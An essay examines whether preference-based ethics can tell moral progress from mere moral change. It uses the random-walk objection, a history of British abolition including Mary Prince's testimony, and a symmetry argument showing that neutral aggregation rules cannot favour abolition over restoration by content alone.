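# Moral Progress and Preference Change: Can a Preference-Based Ethics Tell One Direction from the Other?

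## Moral progress, preferences, and the problem of direction

Moral change is any lasting shift in a society's moral attitudes, rules or practices. Moral progress is moral change for the better. Albersmeier notes in *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022) that writers who want an undisputed example of progress most often cite the abolition of chattel slavery in Britain and the United States in the nineteenth century. She also suspects that the habit of starting from examples reflects the appeal of the idea itself, which seems to come more from intuition than from theory.

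Theories that base morality on what people prefer have particular trouble with the intuition. A Virginia planter in 1850 wanted a society with slavery, and most Virginians today want one without it. If morality is only a matter of preference, then one preference replaced another, and calling the later one better seems only to report that we hold it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *Is Morality Preference?* presents this dispute between Subhan, who holds that moral judgments are a kind of wanting, and Obert, who thinks there is more to them. Obert's evidence is moral progress, such as free speech, democracy, mass protests against wars, and the end of slavery. Subhan replies that we would have the same impression of progress even if morality had no direction at all.

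### Change and improvement

The philosopher Federico Bina calls moral change a descriptive concept and moral progress an evaluative one. A historian can chart the growth of antislavery opinion without approving of it, but to call that growth progress is to judge it favourably. On the simplest account, which Bina takes from Dale Jamieson, moral progress occurs when a later state of affairs is better than an earlier one, or when right acts become more common. Bina finds this far too thin, and he is surely correct, since it leaves open in what respect the later state is better and which acts are right.

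Attitudes and practices can also change separately. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, asks whether societies improve at least in what they say about right and wrong, even if their behaviour lags. His example is aggressive war, which people once celebrated and most now condemn, though states still sometimes wage it. Practices can also change while attitudes stay the same, as when a planter frees his workers because cotton is no longer profitable.

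Bina draws a related distinction between "morally desirable change" and "progress in morality". Morally desirable change is any development with morally welcome effects, including economic growth or a new medicine. Progress in morality is narrower and concerns people's moral norms, sentiments and reasoning. Some theorists treat progress in morality as the more genuine kind, while Hanno Sauer, another philosopher of moral progress, thinks the distinction is useless. But it matters a good deal for preference-based theories. Abolition ended the lawful sale and ownership of people, and a preference-based theory can rate that change by what the people involved wanted. Abolition also went along with a spreading conviction that owning people is wrong. That conviction is itself a new preference, and it is much less clear how a theory based only on preferences could rate it.

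### Preferentism and its two forms

Preferentism is the family of views that base moral assessment entirely on preferences. Some works call it "preferentialism", including the thesis *Changing preferences*, which studies what such views imply when preferences shift over time. The name covers two different claims.

Normative preferentism holds that outcomes are better the more they satisfy the preferences of those concerned. In its best-known version, preference utilitarianism, the value of outcomes determines what people should do. A normative preferentist can in principle call abolition an improvement. If enslaved people wanted freedom more than their owners wanted to keep them enslaved, abolition satisfied preferences better than slavery had.

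A reform can change the preferences that were supposed to judge it. Abolition, for example, could be judged by the wants people had before it or by the wants they and their descendants had afterwards. *Changing preferences* distinguishes two kinds of theory that handle this differently. Outcome-bound theories rate each outcome only by the preferences that exist within it. Outcome-transcendent theories also allow preferences from outside the outcome to count, so what people want in one possible future may affect the value of another. The thesis rejects outcome-transcendent theories, arguing that they give implausible results where preferences change and do not fit a consequentialist framework, in which the value of outcomes settles what to do. It concludes that a preference utilitarian should place value in the satisfaction of a preference and not in the thing preferred. When a person wants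 freedom, the value then lies in her getting what she wants. The drawback is that a society whose members thoroughly want what they have will score well, whatever they have.

Metaethical preferentism holds that a moral judgment is a preference or a similar attitude, or is true only relative to one. To judge that slavery is wrong is then to be against slavery, or to say something that is true relative to a standpoint opposed to it. Because the view does not rank outcomes, its difficulty with moral progress is separate from the question of how to add up satisfactions. When a modern reader judges that abolition was progress and a planter judges that it was ruin, both are expressing attitudes, and it is hard to see what gives the modern attitude more authority.

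Someone can hold either view without the other. A philosopher might be a normative preferentist but not a metaethical one, believing it an objective fact, true whatever anyone thinks, that only the satisfaction of preferences matters. Another might accept the metaethical view that moral judgments are attitudes but reject the normative view, because he opposes slavery for degrading people and would still oppose it even if everyone involved came to prefer it.

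Metaethical preferentism implies nothing about what makes a practice good. It therefore does not support the familiar argument that morality is preference, past societies preferred slavery, and so slavery was as good for them as its absence is for us. People who argue this way conflate metaethical preferentism with the normative claim that a practice is good when people prefer it, which the conclusion requires. If we accept that normative claim, the preferences of enslaved people count too, and the premise that past societies preferred slavery leaves them out.

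Normative preferentists often accept a further constraint, neutrality about preference change. A neutral judge gives no weight to what a preference is for, and considers only who holds it, when, how strongly and how it was formed. She may discount a preference produced by threats or indoctrination, for instance, or favour the preferences of people now alive, but she may not discount a man's wish to own other people because of its content. If he wants a larger garden just as strongly, and formed both wishes in the same way, they count the same. Neutrality also applies to moral preferences, meaning preferences about which rules should hold for everyone. A Londoner's wish that slavery should end gets no more weight for its content than his neighbour's wish that it should continue.

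There is a reason for the constraint, though it may look perverse. A theorist who gives moral weight to the content of a preference is relying on a moral standard other than preference. The standard theory of rational choice has a similar gap. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises "preferentist" approaches to making AI systems act on human values, partly because expected utility theory covers how an agent should pursue its preferences under uncertainty but not which preferences are acceptable.

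The question has several rival metaethical answers. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, so opponents of slavery could have been right before anybody agreed with them. Expressivists hold that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe facts. Quasi-realists start from this view and try to justify talk of moral truth, error and progress. Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only by the standards of some person or society, so "slavery is permissible" may be true by a planter's standards. Constructivists hold that moral truth is determined by the results of a procedure, such as what people would agree to under fair conditions, and a popular practice could fail that test. Expressivism falls under metaethical preferentism, as does relativism when the standards are preferences. Constructivism does so only if preferences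 are the procedure's only inputs.

Moral progress ought to help decide between these positions, but Albersmeier finds that philosophers seldom say exactly how. Realists tend to mention it almost casually as a point in their favour. She names Michael Huemer as an exception, because he argues that the existence of moral facts best explains the historical movement towards liberal values. Anti-realists typically concede that the appearance of progress challenges their view, then try to explain away the realist implication. Jesse Prinz, for instance, does this by appealing to non-moral standards of evaluation. Both sides take the appearance of progress seriously, whereas Subhan does not.

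### The random walk

People who doubt moral progress often complain that the judgment is circular. Holden Karnofsky, in *"Moral Progress" vs. the Simple Passage of Time*, reports the objection from his own readers: we judge the past by the standards of today and conclude that today is better. Schwitzgebel's sceptic calls this close to an analytic truth, one that holds by the meaning of the words. Anyone who accepts the prevailing views of a period will think earlier views further from correct, and someone raised on Spartan warrior values would think the same of ours. (Schwitzgebel admits a complication, since people also like to complain that the young fall short of some imagined past.)

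Subhan's version is sharper because it explains why history looks like a long climb, as well as why people think well of the present. Yudkowsky restates it in a follow-up, *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008). If the only measure of progress is difference from one's current state, a random walk, in which chance alone decides each step, will look like inevitable progress.

A society's morality can be modeled as a point on a line that moves one unit up or down at each step, with equal probability and independently of earlier steps. The gap between its position *n* steps ago and its position today is the sum of the *n* steps in between. When that sum is squared, each step multiplied by itself gives 1, while the products of different steps are +1 as often as −1 and so average to 0. The average squared gap is therefore *n*, and the typical distance (the root-mean-square, or square root of that average)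 is √*n*. The typical distance from today's position is 10 at 100 steps back, 5 at 25 steps back, and 0 now.

A chronicler who plotted those distances would see a society approaching the values of the present, although no step was aimed at any goal. The approach would even seem to accelerate, since the first 75 of the 100 steps close 5 units and the last 25 close the other 5. Individual walks are more ragged than the average, but they all end at zero because the distance from today to today is zero. An observer halfway along would have drawn a curve of the same shape ending at her own values. Yudkowsky jokes that extending such a chart yields the prediction that "the future will be even less different from the present than the present." In fact, the typical distance will be 5 again 25 steps from now, so anyone who reads the falling distance as moral progress must also count whatever comes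 next as decline.

The effect persists in a more detailed model of morality. Schwitzgebel imagines twenty-six values, each running from −1 to +1, so that one society might rate racial egalitarianism at +0.8 and another at −0.3. When each value drifts randomly and independently, the squared distances add up and the curve keeps its general shape. The limits at −1 and +1 flatten the curve in the remote past, but it still falls to zero at the present.

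Yudkowsky considers several replies and finds none of them satisfactory. One is that people generally don't think their own morality is the best possible, and can imagine descendants who know better. Yudkowsky himself is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily picture a later civilisation that counts them as people and condemns ours for how it treated them. This reply answers the crudest version of the challenge, but it does not show that any past change was an improvement. Another reply defines progress by its content, for example as people helping each other more. But then a world in which everyone helps all the time is the best possible by definition, and the computer scientist John McCarthy compared such a life to ants following one another round in a circle. One can still sensibly ask whether more helping would be better, which suggests that "better" does not simply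 mean "more helping". A definition also does not explain how change for the better begins. If progress means more democracy, some society without the ideal of democracy must once have acquired it, and Yudkowsky wants to know how. He is therefore asking for a mechanism that produces progress as well as a direction that defines it.

Whether moral change has a direction is partly an empirical question, and Schwitzgebel outlines a test. He contrasts the Random Walk Theory with an Arc of History Theory, on which values tend slowly and unevenly towards the objectively best set. If the Arc of History Theory is right and the best value on some dimension is +0.8, cultures near +0.8 should stay there or soon return, and cultures at −0.6 should drift towards it over a long period, with setbacks. Under a random walk, no value should be hard to leave, and trends should run in both directions across cultures.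 A survey of moral values across many cultures and centuries could in principle distinguish the two theories, though he expects it would be difficult to do well.

Such a survey would be worth having, but even a clear result would settle less than it seems to. If cultures that give up slavery rarely return to it, that would be strong evidence that the change isn't random. It would not show that the change is good, since conquest, rising wealth or effective propaganda could also push many societies the same way and hold them there. Nor would randomness show that abolition wasn't an improvement. If slavery is worse than its absence, a society that abolished it by accident still improved. The random-walk challenge therefore removes one kind of evidence that abolition was progress, namely that past societies resemble ours more the more recent they are, but it does not refute the claim.

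An answer has to supply a standard of betterness that is not simply resemblance to ourselves. Bina holds that any theory of moral progress needs such a standard, an account of value that independently justifies it, and a reliable way to check whether a given change meets it. He does not require a picture of the perfect society. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who remarked that someone choosing between a Picasso and a Dalí is not helped by knowing that the ideal picture is the *Mona Lisa*. To judge abolition, we have to compare society with slavery to society without it. We also don't need a verdict on the whole of history, and Bina reports wide agreement that scholars should avoid one, because over so long a span there are usually too many variables to connect causes with effects.

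One way to test a proposed standard of moral progress is to ask whether it could ever rank a past practice above a present one, or a future reform above both. "Fewer people are the property of others" could, but "more people think as we do" could not. A preferentist has to find a standard that passes this test using preferences alone, and a neutral preferentist has to do so without considering what the preferences are for.

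Nine cases test whether that is possible. The first six are British abolition, two societies that each prefer their own rules, a count of what the enslaved wanted, a contented slave, a slaveholder who learns the facts, and a future society with unfamiliar morals. The last three are equal standing as a measure of progress, emancipation as a test of moral beliefs, and measured shifts in moral opinion.

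## The abolition of British colonial slavery: what changed, and for whom

For most of the eighteenth century, few Britons thought about the Atlantic slave trade, and those who did believed it could not be changed, according to the historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy (2023) in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*. By 1838 Parliament had banned the trade, abolished slavery in the colonies and ended the forced labour system that replaced it. It helps to separate three changes that are usually described as one: what free Britons thought right, what the law allowed, and how far enslaved people could live as they wished. The law changed in steps, some way behind opinion, and the lives of the enslaved changed later still. Only the change in opinion replaced one preference with another, which is the kind of change that troubles a preferentist.

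### From the first Quaker protests to 1838

Organised opposition began among the Quakers, a small Protestant denomination whose members had owned slaves since they first arrived in the Americas. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, describes how purists among them came to regard slaveholding as un-Quaker and made giving it up a test of whether someone was a Quaker in spirit. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but Parliament quickly dismissed the petition. Four years later campaigners founded a national society against the trade, and nine of its twelve founding members were Quakers.

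The movement then grew fast. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that a 1788 petition from Manchester carried 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population, and counts at least 12,124 petitions to Parliament between 1778 and 1833. William Wilberforce first moved in the Commons to abolish the slave trade on 12 May 1789, but *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (Baker, 2024) notes that the measure took another eighteen years to pass.

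The Act of 1807 banned the buying, transporting and selling of enslaved people. It did not ban slavery itself, and some 700,000 people were still enslaved in the British West Indies when it came into force in 1808. The abolitionists had chosen this limit because the planters' lobby, the West India Interest, treated any attack on slavery as an attack on property. They also expected that conditions would improve once the trade stopped, and that slavery would then gradually disappear. By 1823 they could see that conditions had not improved, and they began a campaign for gradual emancipation. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led it in the Commons, hoped for the extinction of slavery "though not speedily".

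Around 60,000 enslaved people rose in Jamaica at Christmas 1831. When reports of the brutal suppression reached the Commons, MPs called for immediate emancipation to avoid further bloodshed. Younger abolitionists had already lost faith in gradual emancipation and formed the Agency Committee in 1831. At the 1832 general election, over 200 candidates who had pledged to support immediate abolition won seats. Parliamentary reform had removed most of the rotten boroughs, where planters had been able to install their allies. In 1833 an estimated fifth of British men over fifteen signed petitions for abolition.

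The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833 and took effect on 1 August 1834. It freed children under six at once. Everyone else became an "apprentice" who had to work unpaid for the former owner for three quarters of the working week, over four to six years, according to King's Collections, a King's College London history site. Apprentices earned wages for the remaining quarter and could buy their way out early. The Act also forbade employers to separate families, according to The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, but it kept apprentices tied to their estates. Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838.

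Parliament compensated the slave-owners but not the people they had owned. It paid £20 million, which Baker puts at 40 per cent of government spending in 1833 and Figueroa and Fouka at 5 per cent of GDP. Researchers at University College London have documented awards to 46,000 slave-owners, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of university research. Owners claimed on a form that sorted enslaved people by type of work and gave each class a value in sterling. Some owners thought the scheme unfair to them, and one complained, "Is it just that the unfortunate proprietor should be the only sufferer?" The Treasury did not finish paying off the debt until 2015.

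### A new preference among free Britons

Brown thinks antislavery sentiment was already widespread in Britain by the 1780s, decades before abolition in 1833. Nearly every moral and religious tradition had described slavery as in some way against nature. People who learned how the trade worked were horrified, but went on as before. He compares this to eating meat, which many people suspect is cruel but continue to do because everyone does it. On his account, the campaigners turned a common discomfort into a demand that the law change. That is still a change in moral preference, even if people had believed all along that slavery was cruel.

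The new preference was also narrower than the one most people hold now. Nearly all the abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before, and almost everyone on the European side still believed in racial inferiority. In one sentence of the 1833 Act, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, Parliament declared it "just and expedient" to free the enslaved and promised compensation to the persons "hitherto entitled" to their services. A modern reader agrees with the first half and is likely to find the second bizarre. Parliament had moved closer to present opinion, but, as the random walk showed, that does not by itself prove moral progress.

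### What enslaved people already wanted

Mary Prince was enslaved in Bermuda, on Turk's Island and in Antigua, and later told her story in London to a friend who wrote it down. The book was published in 1831 and is now in DocSouth, a digital collection at the University of North Carolina. In Antigua, while her owners were away, she took in washing and sold coffee and yams to ships' captains, and saved about a hundred dollars towards her freedom. Her owner, John Wood, twice sent her off in anger to find a buyer. She found one both times, but he refused to sell, and she was whipped the day after the first attempt. When Prince asked to buy her own freedom, Wood's wife demanded to know who had put the idea into her head, and Prince answered, "To be free is very sweet."

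The Woods took her to England in 1828. They had no legal power to keep her there, and she left after they threatened several times to turn her out. But her husband, a carpenter who had bought his own freedom, was in Antigua, and antislavery lawyers told her that she would become a slave again if she returned. Wood refused to free her on any terms. "I would rather go into my grave than go back a slave to Antigua," she told them. She could not live as she wished, even among people who thought slavery wrong and in a country whose law treated her as free.

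Prince had heard English people claim that slaves were happy and did not want to be free. She replied that she had never heard a slave say so, and that anyone who made that claim was "either ignorant or a lying person". Her editor noted that he had kept this passage as near as possible to her own words. The antislavery campaign had every reason to publish such a passage, but Prince's actions were consistent with it. She had worked for years to buy her freedom and had been whipped for trying, and her husband had bought his.

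In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, Brown stresses that enslaved people did whatever they could to escape slavery, alone and together. They ran away, founded free communities in the backcountry and sometimes killed the families that held them. Those who disobeyed could lose an arm or an ear. Such punishments could keep a plantation quiet whether or not its workers consented, so quiet is poor evidence of consent. A rising of 60,000 people despite these threats is strong evidence that they did not consent.

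Prince also had a definite idea of freedom. English servants, she said, got wages and could leave a bad master for another: "That's just what we want." She did not mind hard work. By her standard, the reform of 1834 gave little, since apprentices were still unpaid for most of their labour and could not simply leave. Full emancipation in 1838 gave much more, but not everything. The Understanding Slavery Initiative, an educational project, reports that early proposals for emancipation included vagrancy laws against leaving a plantation and a ban on owning more than a garden plot. The historian Szostak also warns against assuming that freed people's lives immediately became much better.

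Even so, emancipation mostly gave people what they already wanted. Prince wanted freedom in 1820, just as she did in 1838. A normative preferentist can count this part of abolition as an improvement without deciding whether to judge it by people's preferences before the reform or after it, because the enslaved had the same preference at both times. That judgment depends on what people in Antigua and Jamaica were seeking at the time, not on resemblance to modern values. But the owners wanted the opposite, and a preferentist still has to say how their wishes weigh against those of the enslaved.

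Abolition under the 1833 Act still depended on free Britons, who had the votes. If their new preference is to count as an improvement too, and not only as good luck for other people, it matters where it came from.

### Money, honour and argument

The longest-running dispute is over whether abolition served Britain's economic interests. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from slavery helped to finance British industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. By then, he argued, the colonies' profits were falling and their protected markets had become an obstacle to manufacturers. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain gave up a flourishing business against its own interest. British ships carried more than half of the captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805 the British West Indies produced more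 than half the world's sugar. Figueroa and Fouka cite an estimate that Britain's antislavery policy cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

Drescher seems to have won the argument about profits. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that Drescher had undercut a vital part of the Williams thesis, and Brown knows of no slaveholding society in the Americas that gave up slavery because it had stopped being profitable. Another part of the thesis has held up better. The economic historian Wright (2020) defends the claim that British industry had once depended on slavery but no longer needed it by the nineteenth century. The two positions are compatible, since slavery could remain profitable after British industry stopped depending on it.

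Figueroa and Fouka tried to separate interests from values in the historical record. They found that, among 9,134 English parishes, those that industrialised more also sent more antislavery petitions. On a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, manufacturers were the largest group of signatories and signed earlier than merchants or attorneys. MPs with industrial interests were more likely to vote for low compensation and better terms for apprentices. Only one manufacturer among the MPs had links to West Indian plantations, compared with 30 per cent of the merchants and 15 per cent of the gentry.

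Interest alone does not explain these votes, though. Only 7 per cent of titled MPs had links to slave ownership, yet titled MPs were no more supportive of abolition than the merchants. Figueroa and Fouka also counted moral words in the speeches of 1832 and 1833. Industrialists spoke more than others about harm and fairness, and less about loyalty and authority, even when the subject was not slavery. Aristocrats tended to do the opposite. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that interests and values both mattered. Their word list comes from modern psychology and may not suit speeches of the 1830s, and their working paper had not been peer reviewed. But they also looked for signs that free-trade views or direct gain drove the industrialists' votes and found none, though these men had little to lose from abolition.

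In their model, a group that already held antislavery values grew richer, could afford to campaign, and made it easier for others with similar values to join. Power shifted between people with different preferences, which could have happened without persuading any planters or bishops. This explanation fits poorly with the idea that abolition happened because the British changed their minds about slavery.

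National honour and personal ambition also contributed to abolition. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, credit the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah with showing how concerns about honour helped to bring about several "moral revolutions". During the quarrel with the American colonies in the 1770s, Americans blamed British slave merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. These accusations made slavery harder to ignore in Britain. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the most important English abolitionist, joined the cause in his early twenties partly to make his name. Brown does not think this made him insincere, since almost every abolitionist had another purpose that mattered to him as much as ending slavery.

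The philosopher Nigel Pleasants doubts that moral argument could have ended slavery by itself, and the long record of failed arguments supports his view. Medieval lawyers had classed slavery as contrary to natural law, and the friar Bartolomé de las Casas had challenged the enslavement of Native Americans at the Spanish court in the sixteenth century, yet churches went on owning slaves. But some defences of slavery did lose support in the decades before abolition. One held that slaves were captives from just wars whose captors had spared their lives, so that slavery was a merciful substitute for death. By the later eighteenth century people had come to treat this as a convenient fiction, and Brown thinks that made a difference.

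Julia Hermann, another philosopher of moral progress, holds that beliefs and institutions change together, and that the main cause is a change in the social, economic and epistemic conditions under which people judge and act. Two of Brown's examples show how hard it can be to tell cause from effect. Revulsion at the whipping of slaves contributed to the later revulsion at flogging in the Royal Navy, and the movement for women's rights grew directly out of the antislavery campaign. Some of the values that seem to explain abolition may therefore have resulted from it.

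### Could it have gone otherwise?

Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) argues that British abolitionism was "deeply contingent". It depended on the particular conditions that followed Britain's loss of its American colonies, when many groups, including evangelicals and Quakers, found that the cause also served their own ends. The movement had no real precedent and arose when the slave trade was at its height. The philosopher William MacAskill relies on this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he describes a "moment of plasticity" in which values could have developed in several ways. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the peculiarity of the moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. Both Brown and MacAskill reject the idea that slavery was bound to end, and Brown thinks it could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

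On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Brown responded to listeners' objections. One was that industrialisation would have ended slavery sooner or later, because societies tend to grow more tolerant as they become richer and better educated. Brown calls this wishful thinking, since Rome was rich and held enormous numbers of slaves, and the wealthiest European nations of the eighteenth century were deeply committed to slavery. To the objection that forced labour is useless in an advanced economy, he answers that Roman slaves worked as bureaucrats, and that owners have always wanted slaves for domination, display and sex as well as for profit.

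Szostak offers a better reply, which is that slavery and serfdom largely disappeared in the same period across a wide range of states, and this suggests common causes. Brown's view that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force would explain part of this pattern. But Brown's claim is too sweeping, because the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, overthrew slavery in a revolution that began in 1791, as Brown emphasises elsewhere. British diplomacy may explain the end of the Dutch and Portuguese slave trades, but it hardly explains the end of serfdom.

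If Brown is even partly right, however, the worldwide retreat of slavery is weaker evidence than it looks. A survey of the kind Schwitzgebel proposes would find dozens of societies moving away from slavery, which would be impressive if each had done so independently. But if many of them were responding to the same navy, they are closer to one observation than to dozens.

### Why the causes matter

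Abolition was still an improvement. Brown doubts that it was inevitable but regards the end of legal slavery as indisputable progress, though he adds that European powers later used the suppression of slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa. Buchanan and Powell give an older example of a good result from doubtful motives. In 212 the emperor Caracalla extended Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire, perhaps only to raise taxes and find recruits. They see the edict as an improvement whatever his motives, but reserve "moral progress in the robust sense" for changes that exercise or improve people's moral capacities. They think abolition qualifies because moral appeals helped campaigners overcome strong self-interested opposition.

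A bad pedigree can undermine the claim that abolitionists' beliefs tracked a fact. A belief tracks a fact if it responds to that fact, so that the belief would probably have been different if the fact had been. Someone who turned against slavery purely to embarrass the Americans would have done so whether or not slavery was wrong. His opinion might be correct, but the fact that he holds it is no evidence for it. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* describes two ways to defend one side of a moral disagreement without simply assuming that it is right. A "theory of error", Bernard Williams's phrase, explains why the other side went wrong. A vindicating argument tries to show that one's own side formed its judgment under better conditions for judging.

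Economic explanations can help with both. Figueroa and Fouka found that manufacturers mostly had no stake in slavery, so there is less reason to discount their opposition as self-interest. A person with no stake in a practice is better placed to judge it than a person who lives off it. The planters lived off slavery, so their judgment is the one that needs a theory of error. Contingency is also less of a problem than it may seem. Brown's evidence is that the movement might never have started, but a discovery can depend on luck.

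A realist will say that the abolitionists were tracking a moral fact. A preferentist needs no such fact, because the abolitionists could track what enslaved people wanted. They did this poorly at first, and Brown remarks that the early abolitionists never really asked the enslaved what they wanted for themselves. By 1831 the campaign was at least publishing Mary Prince's answer, and a British reader who turned against slavery after reading it was responding to the preferences of enslaved people.

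## Two societies that each prefer their own rules

We can see how much of the case for abolition rests on what enslaved people wanted by leaving out their wishes for now and counting only free people's moral preferences. Preferentists don't have to accept this restriction, but one who wants to call the change in free people's opinion itself an improvement has to find the grounds in those preferences.

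Suppose a society has 100 free adults, of whom 90 favour permitting slavery and 10 favour freedom for everyone. Over the next generation the society abolishes slavery, and at the end of it there are again 100 free adults, of whom 10 favour permitting slavery and 90 favour freedom for everyone. Everyone at both dates feels equally strongly and came to their view in the same sort of way.

A preferentist could judge the change by the earlier preferences, by the later ones, or by the sum of both. She could also require unanimity, calling one rule better only if everybody at both dates prefers it. Earlier preferences favour slavery by 90 to 10 and later preferences favour freedom by 90 to 10, so the sum is a tie at 100 each. Under unanimity, neither rule counts as better, because each has opponents at both dates.

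Swapping the words "slavery" and "freedom" throughout gives a society that starts with 90 supporters of freedom, restores slavery, and ends with 90 supporters of slavery.

| Standard | Society that abolishes slavery | Society that restores slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Slavery better, 90 to 10 | Freedom better, 90 to 10 |
| Later preferences | Freedom better, 90 to 10 | Slavery better, 90 to 10 |
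| Sum of both dates | Tie, 100 to 100 | Tie, 100 to 100 |
| Unanimity | No verdict | No verdict |

Anyone who applauds the abolition because later preferences favour it must applaud the restoration for the same reason.

### The symmetry argument

The problem affects every neutral rule, including ones much cleverer than these four. The argument goes as follows.

1. A judge compares slavery with freedom using only the free adults' moral preferences at the two dates.
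2. She is neutral, so she gives no weight to what a preference is for.
3. Imagine a mirror society with the same people, dates, strengths of feeling and personal histories, in which everyone who favoured slavery favours freedom and everyone who favoured freedom favours slavery.
4. The two societies differ only in what the preferences are for, and the judge has agreed to give that no weight.
5. So if she ranks freedom above slavery in the original society, she must rank slavery above freedom in the mirror society.
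6. The original society abolished slavery and the mirror society restored it. If she calls the abolition progress, she must call the restoration progress too.

A neutral rule can therefore distinguish one direction of change from the other only by the pattern of preferences, not their content. The pattern includes who holds the preferences, when, how strongly and how they came to hold them.

Under this conclusion, a neutral judge can still count some moral changes as improvements. If support for slavery had fallen from 90 to 5, the sum would favour freedom by 105 to 95, and she could call abolition an improvement on that ground. She would then have to say the same of a restoration during which support for slavery rose from 10 to 95. The argument leaves open that abolition and restoration differ as much as most people think, but a neutral judge can register the difference only if it appears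 in the pattern of preferences.

In the 90/10 case, a neutral judge who also treats all people and both dates alike has to declare a tie. Swapping the labels leaves the preferences unchanged, except that the two dates trade places. Her verdict must then stay the same, because dates make no difference to her, but it must also flip, because she is neutral, and only a tie meets both requirements.

A preferentist might reply that the mirror society could never exist, because people do not come to favour slavery in the way they come to favour freedom. Support for slavery may depend on ignorance, or on an income from slaves. The reply is fair, since how people form a preference is part of the pattern. But it makes the case for abolition depend on evidence about how each side reached its view, and in the example both sides reached their views in the same way.

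### Judging each society from within

Individuals face a similar problem when a choice will change what they want. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage, find her own lacking, and prefer to be single. If she stays single, she will be less exacting and prefer to be married. In his other example, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he leads. The slaveholding society and the free society are like the philosopher's two lives, since most free people in each approve of the rule they have.

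One option is to go by the preferences the philosopher actually ends up with. Oxford is then better if he goes to Oxford, and Sweden is better if he goes to Sweden. Bykvist objects that this makes deliberation pointless, because the philosopher cannot work out which life to choose until he knows which one he will choose. Legislators who judged abolition by later preferences would have the same problem, because they would learn only that the best law is whichever one people will come to accept.

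Another option is to add up all the attitudes a person might have towards each life. Suppose that in life A she would hate both A and B, scoring each at −20, while in life B she would love both, scoring each at +20. Each life's scores sum to zero, although she would be miserable in A and delighted in B. Bykvist sees no reason to let the attitudes she would have had in A count against B, since nobody living B would have them. He is also dissatisfied with the relativist's answer that each life is better relative to the person who leads it, because the philosopher wants to know which life is better without qualification.

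Bykvist's own solution is to let each possible self judge only the life that self would lead. He calls this thinking "diagonally", after a table with a row for each life a person might lead and a column for each life she might judge. Suppose a woman would be indifferent to life A (0) and dislike life B (−2) if she led A, and would like A (8) slightly more than B (6) if she led B. She would prefer A either way, so an economist who considers only her preferences between the two lives will call A better. Bykvist compares how much she would like each life while leading it, 0 for A and 6 for B, and calls B better.

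The diagonal rule concerns one person's well-being, and moral preferences are about how everyone should live, so applying the diagonal rule to societies is a stretch. In the extended version, each free adult scores the rule they live under at +1 if they approve of it and −1 if they do not. The slaveholding society and the free society then both score 90 − 10 = 80.

Stronger feelings can break that tie. If people in the free society feel twice as strongly about their rule, it scores 160 against 80. Freedom is then better, whether the society is abolishing slavery or restoring it. Using only the earlier or only the later preferences cannot give the same answer in both directions, so the diagonal rule improves on both methods. But it still does not favour freedom as such. If people in the slaveholding society had the stronger feelings, slavery would win by 160 to 80.

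### The wishes of earlier generations

Bykvist assumes that a person's attitudes stay constant throughout each possible life, which lets him set aside conflicts between earlier and later preferences. But the free society comes after the slaveholding one, and many of the original 90 wanted slavery to continue after their deaths. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen asks whether a preference utilitarian should weigh such past preferences purely by their strength, as she does present ones. He considers the answers "never", "always" and "sometimes", and finds a serious difficulty with each.

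Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects the simplest reason for never counting past preferences, which is that nobody can satisfy them any more. A preference is satisfied when the thing wanted happens, and people readily understand what carrying out a deathbed wish would mean. A better reason is that only the pleasure people take in getting what they want has value, and the dead feel none. But this also implies that preferences about things outside a person's own experience have no value. Rønnow-Rasmussen, for example, wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he will ever know that they are.

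Most moral preferences are about more than the experience of the person who holds them. A Manchester manufacturer who signed a petition wanted freedom for people in Jamaica whom he would never meet. If only his pleasure counts, a false report of emancipation would have satisfied him as well as emancipation did. Excluding the dead slaveholders' preferences because the dead feel no pleasure therefore also discards most of what living abolitionists wanted.

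If past preferences always count by their strength, they can outweigh what people want now. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited a house from his parents and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but now mildly favours it. Her old preference was stronger than her new one, so Tom should apparently keep the house against her present wishes. The result is worse in the case of slavery. Suppose the earlier generation felt twice as strongly as the later one. Slavery then gets 180 + 10 = 190 and freedom gets 20 + 90 = 110, although nine in ten living people want freedom.

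The remaining answer is to count only some past preferences. Derek Parfit pointed out that we hold some preferences only on the condition that we will still have them later. A child who wants a toy for her next birthday usually wants it only if she will still want it then, so her parents can ignore the wish if she loses interest. But Bykvist observes that personal ideals are typically not conditional in this way. He wants to be honest in the future even if he stops caring about honesty. An abolitionist wants slavery to stay abolished even if his grandchildren come to like it, and a committed planter could want it preserved even if his grandchildren come to oppose it. Parfit's distinction would therefore exclude few of the preferences that matter here.

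Bykvist has argued elsewhere that preference utilitarians need not satisfy every past desire, and that they can avoid this without dismissing past preferences merely because they are past. Any neutral way of avoiding it would have to treat dead slaveholders and dead abolitionists alike if they held their views in the same way.

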